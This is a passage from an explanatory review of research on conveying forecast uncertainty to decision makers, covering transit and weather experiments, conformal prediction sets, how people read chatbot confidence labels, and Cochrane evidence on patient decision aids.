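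Fernandes and colleagues blame the inflexibility of text that gives a single probability. Someone on the way to an important meeting may want to be 99% sure of catching the bus, while someone going to a casual lunch may accept 85%. A sentence that gives one probability leaves anyone who needs a different one to guess. People may also have read 85% as nearly certain. The researchers see no reason to expect the 60% and 99% versions to perform best in other situations.

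The forecast "The train has an 85% chance of arriving by nine" suits a traveller whose check-in closes at nine. A traveller who could still board at 9:20 needs the probability of arriving by then, which the full distribution would supply.

According to *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), an ideal reader who knew all the experiment's distributions beforehand would have lost nothing by seeing a single time instead of a distribution, because each distribution had a different average and could be identified from it. The same reader would have lost something with the text displays. The real participants didn't know the distributions beforehand. They could only learn the usual spread from experience, and those who saw a single time barely learned it.

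The experiment favored the displays in two ways. The buses arrived with the stated probabilities, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Participants also had 40 trials to practice, which a health office would not get during an outbreak. With the best displays, participants' decisions improved by about 5 percentage points over the experiment, and the comparisons between displays use results from the last trial, after this practice.

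### Weather forecasts

Experiments on weather forecasts by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues are more like the office's work. In one, participants made the decisions a city administrator faces when bad weather may be coming. According to Fernandes and colleagues, people who received information about the forecast's uncertainty decided better than those who did not. Joslyn and LeClerc reported in 2012 that uncertainty forecasts also reduced the effects of forecast errors. Joslyn's group used financial rewards and penalties, so each decision had a clearly best answer, much as the decision to hire a generator does under the cost-loss rule.

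The same group described a misreading that could occur with any advisor that reports ranges. Some people shown a range for the day's highest temperature take its lower end to be the night's lowest temperature. Readers might similarly take plan A's "40 to 260 infections" for the best and worst cases. Those figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the result should fall outside them one time in five.

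A city's precautions don't change the weather, whereas contact tracing is supposed to change the number of infections. Officials can also check a weather forecast within days and learn which forecasts to believe.

### The pull of the average

The airport table in the first section listed an expected arrival time alongside the distribution. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested whether adding an average to a distribution leads people to neglect the spread. The 622 participants managed a fantasy sports team with a 50% chance of winning an award worth $3.17 million in game money, and they could hire a new player for $1 million. Hiring paid off on average if it raised the chance of winning above about 82% (50% + 1/3.17).

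Each chart compared the team's likely scores with and without the player. Suppose the player adds 5 points on average. If the team's score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, the chance of winning rises to 92%, and the player is worth the money. If the standard deviation is about 10.6 points, the chance rises only to 68%, and the player isn't worth the money. The gap between the two averages is equally wide on both charts, so anyone who judges by the gap will make the same choice in both cases.

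Many people seem to ignore the spread of the distributions. Of the 442 participants who gave a usable description of their method, 62% said they went by the distance between the distributions and did not mention the spread. When the spread was wide, people hired players too readily. Averaged over the displays, they were willing to pay for a player when the chance of winning was 9.5 percentage points below the level that justified the price.

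Marking the averages with a line made this error about 2 points worse. When the spread was narrow, the average error was only 0.6 points, in the opposite direction, and the line added 1.7. Among individual displays, the line reliably made decisions worse only for intervals with a wide spread, and better only for dotplots with a narrow one. Marking the average therefore does some harm, but people neglected the spread even without it. In pilot tests of the bus displays, versions with and without the most likely arrival time performed about equally well.

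The display that people read most accurately did not always lead to the best decisions. When people estimated how often the team would score more with the player, they were off by 8.6 percentage points with dotplots and by 12 to 15 points with the other displays. But when the spread was wide, other displays led to less biased decisions than dotplots. An advisor could calculate the chance of reaching the goal under each option, here 50% without the player and 68% with, so that readers don't have to judge it by eye.

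### Sets of possible answers

An advisor can also express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction chooses the set so that it contains the true answer at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90%.

Suppose a model sorts messages by topic, and its developer has 99 past messages with known topics. Each past message gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct topic. The developer ranks the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, for n past cases and an error rate α, the threshold is the score at position

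(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the threshold is 0.93, the set for a new message includes every topic the model gives a probability of at least 7%. A message with topic probabilities of 96%, 3% and 1% gets a set of one topic. A message with 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% gets a set of three.

The method works because a new message from the same source is equally likely to have a score at any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

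The 90% is an average over all messages. If 80% of messages are easy and their sets contain the right topic 97.5% of the time, the sets for the hard messages need to contain it only 60% of the time (0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%). *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that even researchers sometimes describe the guarantee as "personalized", as though it applied to the particular set a person is looking at.

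#### The trial

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested these sets in a preregistered trial, meaning they published their plan beforehand. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence, for example as a company or a politician. One third had no help, one third saw the model's three most likely answers, and one third saw a conformal set. Both kinds of help contained the right answer about equally often, and participants learned how often.

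| | Photos | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set contains the right answer | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Average number of answers in the set | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Gain in accuracy over no help (standard deviations) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain in accuracy over three fixed answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| p-value for the gain over three fixed answers | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 83% | 67% | 91% |

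On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with no help or with three fixed answers. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. The researchers replaced one of their planned datasets and changed the statistical test, but the results are similar enough across tasks that this probably matters little.

Much of the benefit came from sets with only one answer. Such a set is in effect a recommendation, so the trial does not show that people are good at weighing alternatives. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with somewhat larger sets, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%, only slightly above the 55% for three fixed answers. The model alone was right 67% of the time, and it was also more accurate than the people it assisted on the names task.

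#### What a set leaves out

The trial had no group that saw the model's probabilities, so it can't show whether a set is better than a distribution. Hullman and colleagues argue that a set is worse in principle, because it leaves out how likely its members are. If the health office's set contains both "power cut" and "no power cut", the risk of a power cut might be 8% or 50%. The office should hire its generator only if that risk is above 10%, so it can't decide from the set alone.

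A reader given calibrated probabilities can calculate which option has the lowest expected loss, but a reader given only a prediction set needs another strategy. Hullman and colleagues describe people who form their own judgement first and then check whether the set includes it, and others who consider only the answers in the set. A reader might also treat all the members as equally likely, or prepare for the worst of them. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) formalises the cautious approach as choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst probabilities that the guarantee allows. In the outbreak example, preparing for the worst would mean choosing contact tracing, with a range of 40 to 260 infections, over the telephone line, with a range of 30 to 700. That much caution may be sensible in an epidemic but excessive when choosing a train.

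Calibrated probabilities are not enough when the reader has relevant information that the model lacks. For example, an official who has heard that residents distrust contact tracers should not simply accept the advisor's forecast for plan A, even if such forecasts are right on average. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the ideal probability would combine the reader's information with the model's.

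Cresswell and colleagues' tasks are very different from planning because each photo has one right label, whatever the participant does. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out that the usual theory assumes the action doesn't affect the outcome, and extends the theory to choices where it does. For the health office, this could mean a separate range of predicted infections for each plan.

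### Probabilities from a chatbot

A person who asks a language model for advice usually gets a percentage or a phrase, and both are less clear than they look. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, which would make further checking unnecessary. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

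People could also misread an outcome advisor's percentages, because "train, 85%" could mean the train's chance of arriving on time or the advisor's confidence in its own answer. The wording "Out of 100 mornings like this one, the train would arrive by nine on about 85" is longer but harder to misread.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some screenshots indicated high or low confidence with a percentage (85% or 30%), a label, a speech bubble or cautious wording. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. If readers had taken the 30% literally, the gap should have been much larger. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels regardless of whether the answers were right, so the indicators could not have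 helped anyone spot an error. Participants also did not have to act on the answers.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similarly small shift in people's confidence in their own decisions. Their confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it was less certain.

Forecasts in words are no safer than forecasts in numbers. People disagree about what "likely" means, and language models may use such phrases differently from people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) matched GPT-4o's phrases on a set of science questions to average probabilities. "Almost certain" corresponded to 68%, slightly below "I think" at 71%, and "pretty sure" to 100%.

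#### Probabilities for every answer

In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, some participants saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. On visual puzzles, where the AI's top answer was right 60% of the time, people who saw the probabilities got 60.5% right, compared with 24.6% for people working alone. This was the highest score of any group, but with only 20 people per group, the differences between the kinds of AI help were not significant. On logic problems, where the probabilities came from ChatGPT-5, people who saw them got 47.0% right, about the same as people who saw only the answer, whereas the AI's written explanations helped a great deal.

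The researchers also calculated that a simple rule would have got 69.5% of the visual puzzles right. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Choosing the rule after the experiment may have inflated this figure, but the result suggests that people did not fully use the information in the probabilities.

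*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with traffic lights. Its 104 participants chose replies to customers' emails from a list of eight, which an AI had supposedly ranked. One group saw the replies' scores as numbers, and the other saw them as colored lights. In two of the ten emails, the right reply was ranked second. In one of these, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, shown as yellow and red lights. Among people shown numbers, 96% chose the right reply, compared with 84% of those shown lights, perhaps because the red light put them off it. In the other email, the top two scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time, 88% of people shown lights chose the right reply, compared with 66% of those shown numbers.

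A plausible explanation is that people treat the difference between 0.57 and 0.43 as decisive, but see two yellow lights as a tie and go back to the email. Two emails are too few to settle this. But an advisor that gives one plan a 57% chance of success and another 43% may cause the same problem, especially if its forecasts are less accurate than two digits imply.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so they don't show how well people would use a language model's forecasts of what each plan would cause.

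### Patients choosing a treatment

Patient decision aids are the closest large-scale precedent for an outcome advisor. These pamphlets, videos or websites set out a medical decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, including doing nothing, and help people think about what matters most to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* describes them as a supplement to a consultation with a clinician.

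Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published its latest full review of decision aids, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, in January 2024. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues combined 209 randomized trials that compared decision aids with usual care. The trials had 107,698 participants and covered 71 decisions, such as cancer screening and joint replacement.

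| | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| People with accurate perceptions of risk | 1.94 times as many | 25 |
| People whose choice was informed and matched their values | 1.75 times as many | 21 |
| People who left the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

If 30% of patients would perceive risk accurately after usual care, about 58% would after using a decision aid. Using an aid during the consultation lengthened it by only a minute and a half.

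The evidence on knowledge and perceptions of risk is strong. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in the effect on choices because few of the trials measured it. Usual care could mean general information or nothing, so the review can't separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the aids' other information or values exercises. A trial that gave everyone the same aid but showed only one group the probabilities would come closer to testing an outcome advisor.

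The trials measure whether a choice fits the patient's own priorities, and this measure suits such an advisor better than the coins in the bus experiment. Researchers could test a health office's advisor in the same way. They could ask officials to state their priorities, show the forecasts to only some of them, and then compare the two groups on how well they understood each plan's risks and whether their choices matched their stated priorities.

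Patients still have an easier task than the office. A decision aid can often draw its probabilities from studies of thousands of similar patients, and the person choosing usually lives with the result. The office would choose for a whole district, using forecasts for an outbreak nobody has seen before, and some effects of a long quarantine might not appear until years after the officials had left their jobs.
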